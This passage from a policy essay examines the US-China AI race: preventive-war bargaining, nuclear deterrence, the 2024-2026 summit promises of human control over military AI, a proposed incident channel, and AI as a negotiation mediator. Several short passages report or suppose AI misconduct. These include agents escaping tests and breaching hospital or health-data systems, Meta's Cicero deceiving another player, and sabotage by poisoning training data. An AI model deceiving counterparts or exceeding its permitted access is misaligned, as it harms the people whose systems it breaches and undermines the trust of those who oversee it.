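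Weak states do sometimes attack, though, usually when they would get very little from peace. In the table, B gives A the whole field this decade. If B offered only half, peace would be worth at most 0.7 to A, and even a war that A had a 50 per cent chance of winning would look better. Karl Mueller of RAND gives the example of Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the AI race decisively.

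### Would the lead be decisive?

Fearon himself argues that even superintelligence would be unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do so, it would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. His essay appears with Mueller's in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

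A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move launchers at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not make the attacker safe, because a desperate defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or send them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

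Fearon concludes that even an enormous lead in wealth or conventional weapons would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. But AI could help one side seize territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war over Taiwan. That would be a serious loss for the United States, but it would not end the country's independence.

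Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could, for example, control the minds of an enemy's generals, though nuclear weapons would probably not be the most urgent problem then. A system far more intelligent than people might also find a method that nobody has thought of, but a government would have to risk a nuclear war over a weapon that it could not describe. Delaney gives an estimate of more than 50 per cent without a detailed account of how the advantage would be achieved, so Fearon's case is better supported.

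Mazarr raises a different objection. He argues that superintelligence will probably arrive through thousands of small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries will need testing, and new weapons will need factories. If he is right, power may never shift enough in a single jump to exceed the bargaining surplus. Recent progress in AI has been very fast, but even if software improves faster, weapons will still take time to build and field.

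### Would the rival see it coming?

Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe, so a war could start over a decisive advantage that was never possible. His fellow contributor Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

But they would have to be fairly sure that the lead was coming. In the gas-field example, A would attack only if it thought B was more than about 71 per cent likely to get its lead. Experts disagree widely about when such a lead might appear. In the same collection, Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Mueller did not expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s. Mueller defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at a broad range of complex tasks and can improve itself.

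Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not yet see a profound disadvantage approaching, which fits Werbach's view of Beijing's aims. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans go first, then steal what they learn and put it to use more quickly.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that the dangerous period is when neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Her argument is more plausible if the main problem is private information than if it is commitment. In the example, a state that put the chance of a decisive rival lead at 50 per cent would keep the peace, but it would attack if an inspection convinced it that the true figure was 90 per cent. Powell sees a similar pattern in the 1930s, when Britain spent years unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions, then became readier to fight as it learned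 what he wanted. Delaney also notes that transparency could backfire, although he thinks it would probably reduce the risk overall.

### Would an attack work?

A preventive attack on AI would be harder to carry out than the one on Iraq's reactor. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Surviving data centres could continue the work, and copies of the model might be stored anywhere. Even the attack on a single reactor had mixed results, because Iraq then set up a larger, secret nuclear-weapons programme.

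Timing is also difficult. If the attacker moves early, it risks war over a project that might have failed, but if it waits for clear evidence, the project may already have produced AI that can defend it. Mazarr doubts that any obvious threshold separates too early from too late.

Quiet sabotage is more realistic than bombing. It might involve corrupting training data, disabling a power supply or recruiting an employee. Mueller points out that because such methods can require few resources, a state might try them even with a small chance of success. They are also hard to trace, which weakens the victim's threat to retaliate. But attacks subtle enough to stay hidden may not do much damage. A few months' delay would matter only if the attacker could use the time to catch up or was willing to keep attacking. Repeated sabotage would also make it even harder to tell accidents from attacks, the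 danger that Xiao Qian describes.

### Would nuclear weapons deter it?

The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so a full-scale war would cause each side far greater losses than in the gas-field example. In that example, a loss of about 0.17 per side per decade is already enough to prevent an attack.

Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might expect a limited war. The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps a few small nuclear weapons, and count on the victim's fear of nuclear war to prevent an all-out response. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, likewise think that a government fearing for its country's survival might accept some risk of nuclear escalation. A 5 per cent risk of nuclear war is far too high in a dispute over a gas field, but a leader might accept it if he was convinced that the alternative was the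 end of his state.

An attacker who reasoned this way would have to believe both that his own nuclear weapons would soon stop protecting his country and that his rival would not use its nuclear weapons today, while they still worked. Those beliefs are difficult to combine. The second is reasonable if the attack is a minor act of sabotage, but much less so if it is big enough to cripple a national AI industry. The attacks a government could make safely are therefore mostly the ones least likely to stop superintelligence.

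War could also begin without a planned attack. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike on nuclear forces is unlikely even if AI improves its odds of success. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A dispute over Taiwan could become such a crisis, and if one side believed AI was about to weaken its deterrent, it would find it harder to wait.

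### Promising not to use the lead

If the danger comes from what a state might do with its lead, the leading state could try to show that it would not abuse that lead. Patell and Guest call this restraint. The United States would keep developing AI but commit not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it became able to. They argue that this is in America's own interest, because a preventive war would do America great harm even if it won. They note that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to try to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

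Public promises are the simplest method. A president could declare that America will respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face if he broke his word. In the gas-field example, B could take everything next decade, but would have to leave A at least 0.4 to keep A from attacking now. B would keep that promise only if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 0.4. An outside enforcer might be able to impose a penalty that large, but embarrassment probably would not be enough. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A penalty that seems severe today may look trivial to a country that has since become overwhelmingly powerful. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

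Patell and Guest add a "type-shift" problem, which is that a country's intentions can change. Beijing cannot infer from one president's sincere promise what the next president will want, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Washington also cannot easily reassure China by pointing out that private companies build the most advanced models. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the victory as evidence of American state power.

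Stronger measures would make abuse difficult, not just embarrassing. One option is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. Delaney similarly hopes that a superintelligence might refuse to help its own government overpower other countries. China would have to believe that the rule was really in the model, that it worked, and that no one would remove it later. Patell and Guest think that if everyone were certain America was about to gain new powers that no one else had, credible restraint would require major policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

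Their case is stronger when the rival is unsure that the lead will come. Suppose B promises A half of next decade's gas. If A is sure that B will get its lead, A needs to be about 67 per cent confident that B will keep the promise. If A thinks the lead is only 80 per cent likely, 25 per cent confidence is enough. American restraint only has to make waiting look a little better to Beijing than attacking, even if Beijing still thinks America is dangerous. The restraint may not have to last for ever, since China might expect to catch up.

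Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, which is roughly the reverse of MAIM. He doesn't expect promises to be enough when the two sides trust each other so little. He would also have the United States improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and protect its data centres and infrastructure by hardening, hiding and dispersing them. Being able to survive an attack reduces both a state's fear of one and its rival's incentive to launch it.

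The main advantage of this protection over a pledge of good behaviour is that it would work even if nobody believed the promises. But it does little to help a state that fears what its rival's AI will do once finished, and it could make that fear worse. Mueller points out that a country cannot both protect its AI projects as fully as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Hidden data centres would also be harder for a rival to count. An American programme that was growing, dispersing and going underground might look to Beijing very much like preparation to use a decisive lead.

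## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. Since 2024 their leaders have endorsed one sentence about nuclear weapons, started a dialogue, and planned a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials say the two leaders have also promised to keep people involved in major military decisions. The two governments often describe the same meeting differently, so a commitment that only one side reports deserves less weight.

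### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the meeting focused on military uses. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's team included political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation moved towards politics and trade. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

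The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the clearest US-China commitment on military AI, because both governments put it in writing in nearly the same words. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that it was not a formal agreement, since each government had its own reasons to keep people in control and would have done so whatever the other decided. In their view, the two governments negotiated only when and where to state the commitment.

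The Lima statement covers only the final decision to launch. Suppose an AI warning system wrongly reports 40 incoming missiles, and a second system predicts that they will destroy most of the country's launchers in 12 minutes. The president believes both and orders a launch. This would not break the Lima commitment, because a human made the decision.

Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggests dealing with this gap by breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and looking for the risks in each. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and would extend it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect. He leaves the choice of those weapons to unofficial talks.

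### Was there a pact in Beijing?

After Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan in 2025, and both sides promised to pursue cooperation on AI without saying how. Their Beijing summit in May 2026 produced something more definite, but the official texts do not support some outlets' description of it as a signed pact. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists new boards of trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but does not mention AI. The White House announced even the renewed listing of 400 beef facilities, so it would hardly have left out a signed AI agreement.

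Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. A protocol can be a kind of treaty, which may have caused confusion, but Bessent was describing a plan. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the leaders had agreed that month to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

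MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest in dialogue to April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. The two countries' trade negotiators have since taken over most of the coordination on AI because they already meet often, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. The analysis predicts that this will shift the talks towards export controls.

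### The September dialogue

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned September talks as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted solely to AI. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and the Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September.

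The American account, which War on the Rocks quotes, lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives a softer account, in which Xi says the two countries "can" continue their dialogue on AI, work together to prevent its misuse, and keep it under human control. It does not mention an incident channel. China's foreign ministry did say that another exchange was planned for November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

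CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Chinese officials nevertheless called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The choice of term makes little difference in talks, but it would matter in a rule because "super intelligence" could mean all AI or only the most capable kind. Under the narrower meaning, a rule on "super intelligence" would not cover AI software that recognises vehicles in a drone's camera feed.

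On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

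Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. The Straits Times quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

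Bessent described a limit that the leaders had already agreed, but Trump spoke more vaguely of limits still to come. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits, but when the interviewer asked what those were, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's Chinese-language report *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* (2026). At the White House the next day, he said that "we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

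Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presented this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and did not mention military decisions or guardrails. Xinhua did report that the two men agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but it did not say whether the plan will cover AI. It used "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump.

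Neither government has published a text of the military promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says the promise was not in any written statement released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. The public evidence for the promise is therefore mostly Bessent's interview. Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's account, but also with a much weaker understanding.

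Nobody has defined "involved", "autonomous" or "major", and Bessent's three versions would permit different things. The table applies each version to four invented cases.

| Case | A human in "any military decisions" | Not autonomous for "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down a missile | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
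| An officer launches 200 drones, which choose their own targets | Probably forbidden | Forbidden if the attack counts as major | Allowed |
| An officer approves 100 targets in seven minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software fires a salvo of missiles at a fleet on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Probably neither side meant the first version literally, because warships have relied on automatic guns for decades. The third version would allow nearly everything the two armed forces are known to do. The Minab school strike would not have broken any of the three versions, according to what officials have said about it, because the Maven system leaves the final decision to an officer. The false report about the Chinese ship would not have broken any of them either, because people read it and acted on it at every stage.

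Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Even if the promise were well defined, each side would still need a way to check whether the other was keeping it.

It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. Experts had expected it around the time of the Shenzhen summit, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, and either government could count that as the dialogue, although it was not a meeting of specialists on how to test models.

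### How an incident channel would work

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Ohio and locks its patient records. A working channel would need four things to happen:

1. The company notices and tells the Chinese government, as the domestic reporting rules that Paul Triolo considers necessary would require.
2. Chinese officials check the incident against a threshold that the two governments have agreed, and find that it is serious enough to pass on.
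3. Technical staff in Beijing tell their American counterparts when the agent escaped, how it behaves and how to shut it down. Triolo thinks these people could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.
4. If the agent has reached something more dangerous than a hospital, the message goes to the top. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, would have it reach both leaders quickly if the incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

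The threshold for sending a warning is hard to set. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Sisson's colleague Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's health-data portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington would have had to send a warning under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's.

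A low threshold for notification gives the other side earlier warning but obliges each government to reveal more about its companies' mistakes. If the threshold is high, the warning may arrive only after serious damage, when the victim is already deciding how to retaliate.

Another difficulty is that tracing an attack takes time. In the week before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the two governments would have had little information to share through a channel. But a government under attack could still use one to ask the other to check its companies before anyone retaliated, and even a reply of "we are looking into it" might delay retaliation by a day.

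The reply would also have to be believable. Logs showing an agent escaping from a test are more persuasive than a denial, but they may reveal how a company's models and security work. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because no government will use it to announce its own attack, although it might warn that criminals are using one of its companies' models.

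In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. Without such shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if neither country has agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, an endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

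### What the Cold War measures did

In October 1962, long messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send and decode, so the two governments set up a hotline in 1963. In 1987 Washington and Moscow added permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed by the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the system on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The hotline's designers could not have planned for this use, which is an argument for setting up a modest AI channel before anyone knows exactly what it will be for.

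However, the hotline connected governments that owned the weapons they were discussing. In an AI incident, the first people to know what happened will probably work for a private company, and they may have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for acts that the captain of the other ship could see. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them, and the two navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong. American captains cannot check the Shenzhen promise by watching, because they cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering a Chinese drone boat. A closer parallel to the 1972 agreement would be a rule that uncrewed boats must stay a kilometre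 away from crewed warships.

For confidence-building measures between the United States and China, one side not answering is a more familiar problem than an announced exit, such as Russia's from the Vienna Document. Beijing cut off military talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Biden and Xi did not agree to restore the military talks until that November.

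Beijing would therefore be most likely to close an AI channel during a dispute over Taiwan, which is also when the channel would most likely be needed. A channel between technical staff might be less tempting to suspend than meetings between generals, but nobody has tested this. The channel's designers could at least make it renew automatically, as the 1972 agreement did every three years unless one side gave notice. According to War on the Rocks, measures can also become hollow without ending, when negotiating them becomes an end in itself.

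### Unofficial talks

Much of the preparation for these agreements happened outside government. Diplomats call private meetings of experts "Track Two", to distinguish them from official talks. Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of Track Two talks on AI and security since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology. A "Track 1.5" dialogue, which mixes officials with outsiders, met in Beijing in August 2026 with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

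Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in Track Two talks on military AI, says the Lima statement "was only possible" because of years of such talks. As a participant, he has some reason to think well of them, and nobody can show that the statement would have failed without them. Sarah Beran, the top White House official on China after Beijing cut off military contacts, gives a more specific example. She describes floating ideas in Track Two meetings about the level and topics of renewed talks, then taking them back into official negotiations. Both accounts come from KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*.

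Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, told the broadcaster that people speak more candidly in these meetings because they do not have to reach a public consensus. Scott Kennedy, who works on an economic dialogue that includes AI, said the meetings need some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with the meetings than previous administrations were.

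### What each side tells the rest of the world

China presents itself as the country that wants rules for military AI. In a 2021 position paper, it warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage global stability. In September 2026, at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for security dialogues on AI and for "the establishment of rules and governance", Business Standard reports. A Pentagon director responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia represented Washington, which usually sends fairly junior delegations.

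China's support for rules is narrower than it sounds. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed that the talks cover only weapons with certain features, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. That definition would exclude a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own but can be switched off, and few armed forces would want to buy one that can't. China also declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, or the blueprint that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

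The American position has since hardened. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same gathering (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, Trump announced his "joint guardrails" with Xi. Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects to other countries having a say in the rules.

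### A floor, a ceiling or a distraction

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for modest talks. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and that the most important decisions will be made within each country. But he argues that talks can still help each side build safer systems and learn what the other is doing. Without them, leaders will assume that their rival is racing recklessly and ignoring safety.

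This does not require trust, because if Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can ask how they test for it. Only a team that has done the work can keep answering detailed questions about what it tried and what failed. Detailed answers would be evidence that China could act on the risk, though not proof that it will.

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of these talks, and Sheehan thinks Washington should walk away if Beijing offers safety measures only in return for chips. Keeping chip controls out will be hard if the trade negotiators are in charge, as Fudan says.

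Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. McGuire's pessimism is more convincing because he supports limits himself. He has argued that the dialogue should aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

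Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to go well beyond dialogue by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, and says that this "can't wait until 2027". People who share her sense of urgency have reason to see the talks as a distraction, since they limit nothing and let both governments look responsible while they continue to compete. But the talks have not displaced a stronger agreement, because neither government was negotiating one.

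The objection applies more to the Shenzhen promise than to the incident channel. The promise lets both governments claim to have dealt with military AI without changing any weapon or procedure, which may reduce the pressure to do more. The channel would at least give officials a procedure to follow when an incident occurs, at any hour, provided that the two sides settle who answers and what counts as an incident. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written threshold for incidents would be a small result, but it would let each government tell when the other had failed to report one.

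## AI as adviser and mediator in negotiations

The officials negotiating a threshold for reporting AI incidents could use AI to help them. An AI adviser would work for one government, which would give it secret instructions and keep its advice private. An AI mediator would work for both, so each government would have to decide how much to tell it. *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), an Oxford report, predicts that AI will support both the parties to a conflict and their mediators. Advisers will probably come first, because a government can start using one without its rival's consent.

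### What each could do

Suppose negotiators have ten open issues, such as how far apart warships must stay and how soon to report an incident, and each has four possible answers. There are then just over a million possible packages. Teams that settle one issue at a time can miss good trades. If Beijing cares most about American surveillance flights near its coast and Washington cares most about early warning of missile tests, each could concede on the issue it cares less about. Software could score every package, but only if it had information on how much each government cared about each issue. An AI adviser has this information for its own side and must estimate it for the other, while a mediator could have it for both if both governments reported their priorities truthfully.

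An AI adviser or mediator could also draft terms. A model that wrote a clause in English and Chinese could flag phrases that the two sides might read differently, such as "super intelligence". Before its own side made an offer, an adviser could play the other delegation to predict how it would react.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) warns that the skills needed for cooperation are close to those needed for coercion. An AI adviser that is good at working out what a rival would gladly accept may be just as good at working out what the rival could be forced to accept.

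### Comparing secret minimums

Only a mediator could compare the least that each side would accept. Suppose states A and B fish the same waters and want to divide a yearly catch of 100,000 tonnes. If they fail to agree, their patrol boats will keep chasing each other's trawlers. A would rather take any share above 40,000 tonnes than let this continue, and B would take any share above 45,000. Neither wants to reveal its figure, because the other would then offer only that much.

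Each side gives its figure to the mediator, which announces only whether the two add up to 100,000 or less. They add up to 85,000, so the mediator announces that a deal is possible, and neither side learns the other's figure. This part doesn't require AI, because cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two parties can compare secret numbers without showing them to anyone, even a mediator. AI would help more when a minimum isn't a single number, for example if A would accept fewer fish in return for a promise not to arrest its crews.

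The two states still have to divide the remaining 15,000 tonnes. Suppose the mediator gives each side its stated minimum plus half of what is left. If both are honest, A gets 47,500 tonnes. If A claims to need 50,000 and B is honest, A gets 52,500. A's exaggeration might rule out a deal, but the risk can be worth taking. The table assumes that B will be honest and that A thinks B's minimum is equally likely to be anything from 30,000 to 70,000 tonnes.

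| A claims to need | Chance of a deal | A's average gain over its true minimum, if there is a deal | A's average gain, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (the truth) | 75% | 7,500 | 5,625 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| 60,000 | 25% | 22,500 | 5,625 |

A does best by adding 10,000 tonnes to its true minimum. B has a similar reason to exaggerate. If both add 10,000, their claims total 105,000 tonnes and the mediator wrongly announces that no deal is possible.

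The two states would still have a reason to exaggerate if they were left to agree on the division themselves. If A claims 50,000 of the 100,000 and hears that a deal exists, it knows that B would accept the other 50,000 and can insist on that split. If A had honestly claimed 40,000, it would have learned only that B would accept 60,000.

### What no mediator can do

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even a perfect mediator cannot fully solve this problem. In their theorem, a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether the buyer values it more. Both can walk away, both will lie if they gain from it, and no outsider adds money to the deal. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever a trade would benefit both. A more intelligent mediator would not help, because the parties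 would still have an incentive to lie to it.

The loss can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10,000 to the seller, and likewise to the buyer. The best possible procedure completes a sale only if the buyer values the car at least $2,500 more than the seller does. It misses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but those have the smallest gains, so it still achieves about 84 per cent of the possible benefit.

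The theorem applies only when there is real doubt about whether a deal exists. If everyone knew that A would accept 45,000 tonnes and B 50,000, a mediator could propose a split between those figures without asking either side anything. Some peaceful bargain is almost certainly better than a war between nuclear powers. But it is much less certain that some rule on surveillance flights would suit both Washington and Beijing better than no rule, so exaggeration could easily prevent an agreement there.

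### If the AI could check a claim

The theorem also assumes that nobody can check what the parties say. Suppose A claims that it needs 50,000 tonnes because its patrol boats could take that much by force, and both governments let an AI examine A's naval records, report only whether the claim is true, and then erase what it read. A would gain nothing from a false claim, but a true one would give B good reason to offer more, without A having to reveal where its boats are. B could also learn something if A refused the check, because a state with impressive records would usually want them confirmed.

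An AI mediator would be better at verifying a state's strength than its resolve. It can count the boats listed in a file, but no file shows how many sailors a leader would sacrifice for a fishing ground, and the leader may not know either. A state could also forge its records. Even a bargain based on verified facts would still face the commitment problem if the balance of power later shifted.

### Cicero and the Habermas Machine

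Cicero, an AI system that Meta published in 2022, negotiated on its own behalf in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players make private promises, then all move at once. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program that predicted the other players' moves. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who took part in more than one game. Meta had tried to make it honest, but the AI researcher Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which Cicero, playing France, planned with Germany to attack England while promising to protect England.

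In the board game Diplomacy, as in talks between hostile states, nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. But the game differs from real talks in that its rules list every possible move, all the players have the same goal of winning, and the losers can play again.

Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Group members wrote down their opinions on a political question. One model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The group then criticised the most promising draft, and the system revised it.

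In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants, people rated an AI mediator's statements as clearer and less biased than those by human mediators. They preferred the AI's version in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell after discussions with the AI mediator but not after unmediated ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers warranted.

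A preference of 56 per cent is only modestly better than an even split. The participants were not hiding a minimum demand, and agreeing with a statement did not oblige them to do anything. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that deliberation should not be designed to produce consensus. This objection matters less for a treaty, which needs both governments' consent.

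### Newer experiments

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested an AI mediator in a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey. Each of 164 participants played an online seller, and an AI played the angry buyer. Some had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and the rest had none.

The talks failed in 47 per cent of cases with the AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with no mediator. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI did reduce the negative emotion in sellers' messages, from 0.24 before it spoke to 0.18 afterwards on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators had no significant effect. Another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores for anger agreed only moderately with people's. The AI mediator also suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities,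 compared with 7 per cent for the humans. It seemed to produce better joint results when the two sides had different priorities, but this finding narrowly missed statistical significance.

The human mediators were novices, so the experiment does not show how the AI would compare with a professional. More importantly for talks between states, the mediator could see how much each side valued each issue. Sellers' bonuses were based on the priorities they had stated, so they had little reason to lie. The experiment therefore left out the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, and is better evidence of whether AI can find trades between honest parties.

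In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of AI agents that negotiate on someone's behalf. They asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator, then had the negotiators bargain with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each. Domineering agents got more from the deals they reached, but left less value for the two sides to share.

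The best agent overall prepared at length before each negotiation, working out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both its own gains and the other side's satisfaction. This is encouraging for AI advisers, since governments also have time to prepare. But the parties met only once, had no shared history, and lost nothing except the deal if they failed to agree.

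Results from one model may not apply to another. To reduce this problem, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) repeated its tests on two models. It found that AI agents did better under a structured procedure than when they chatted freely. In a US-China negotiation, each side's software could likewise exchange numbered proposals instead of chatting.

### Peace terms for Ukraine

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has used AI to explore possible settlements of the war in Ukraine. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers gave commercial language models the texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. They asked the models to identify what past agreements had in common and what could block a deal in Ukraine, and then to draft three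 settlements.

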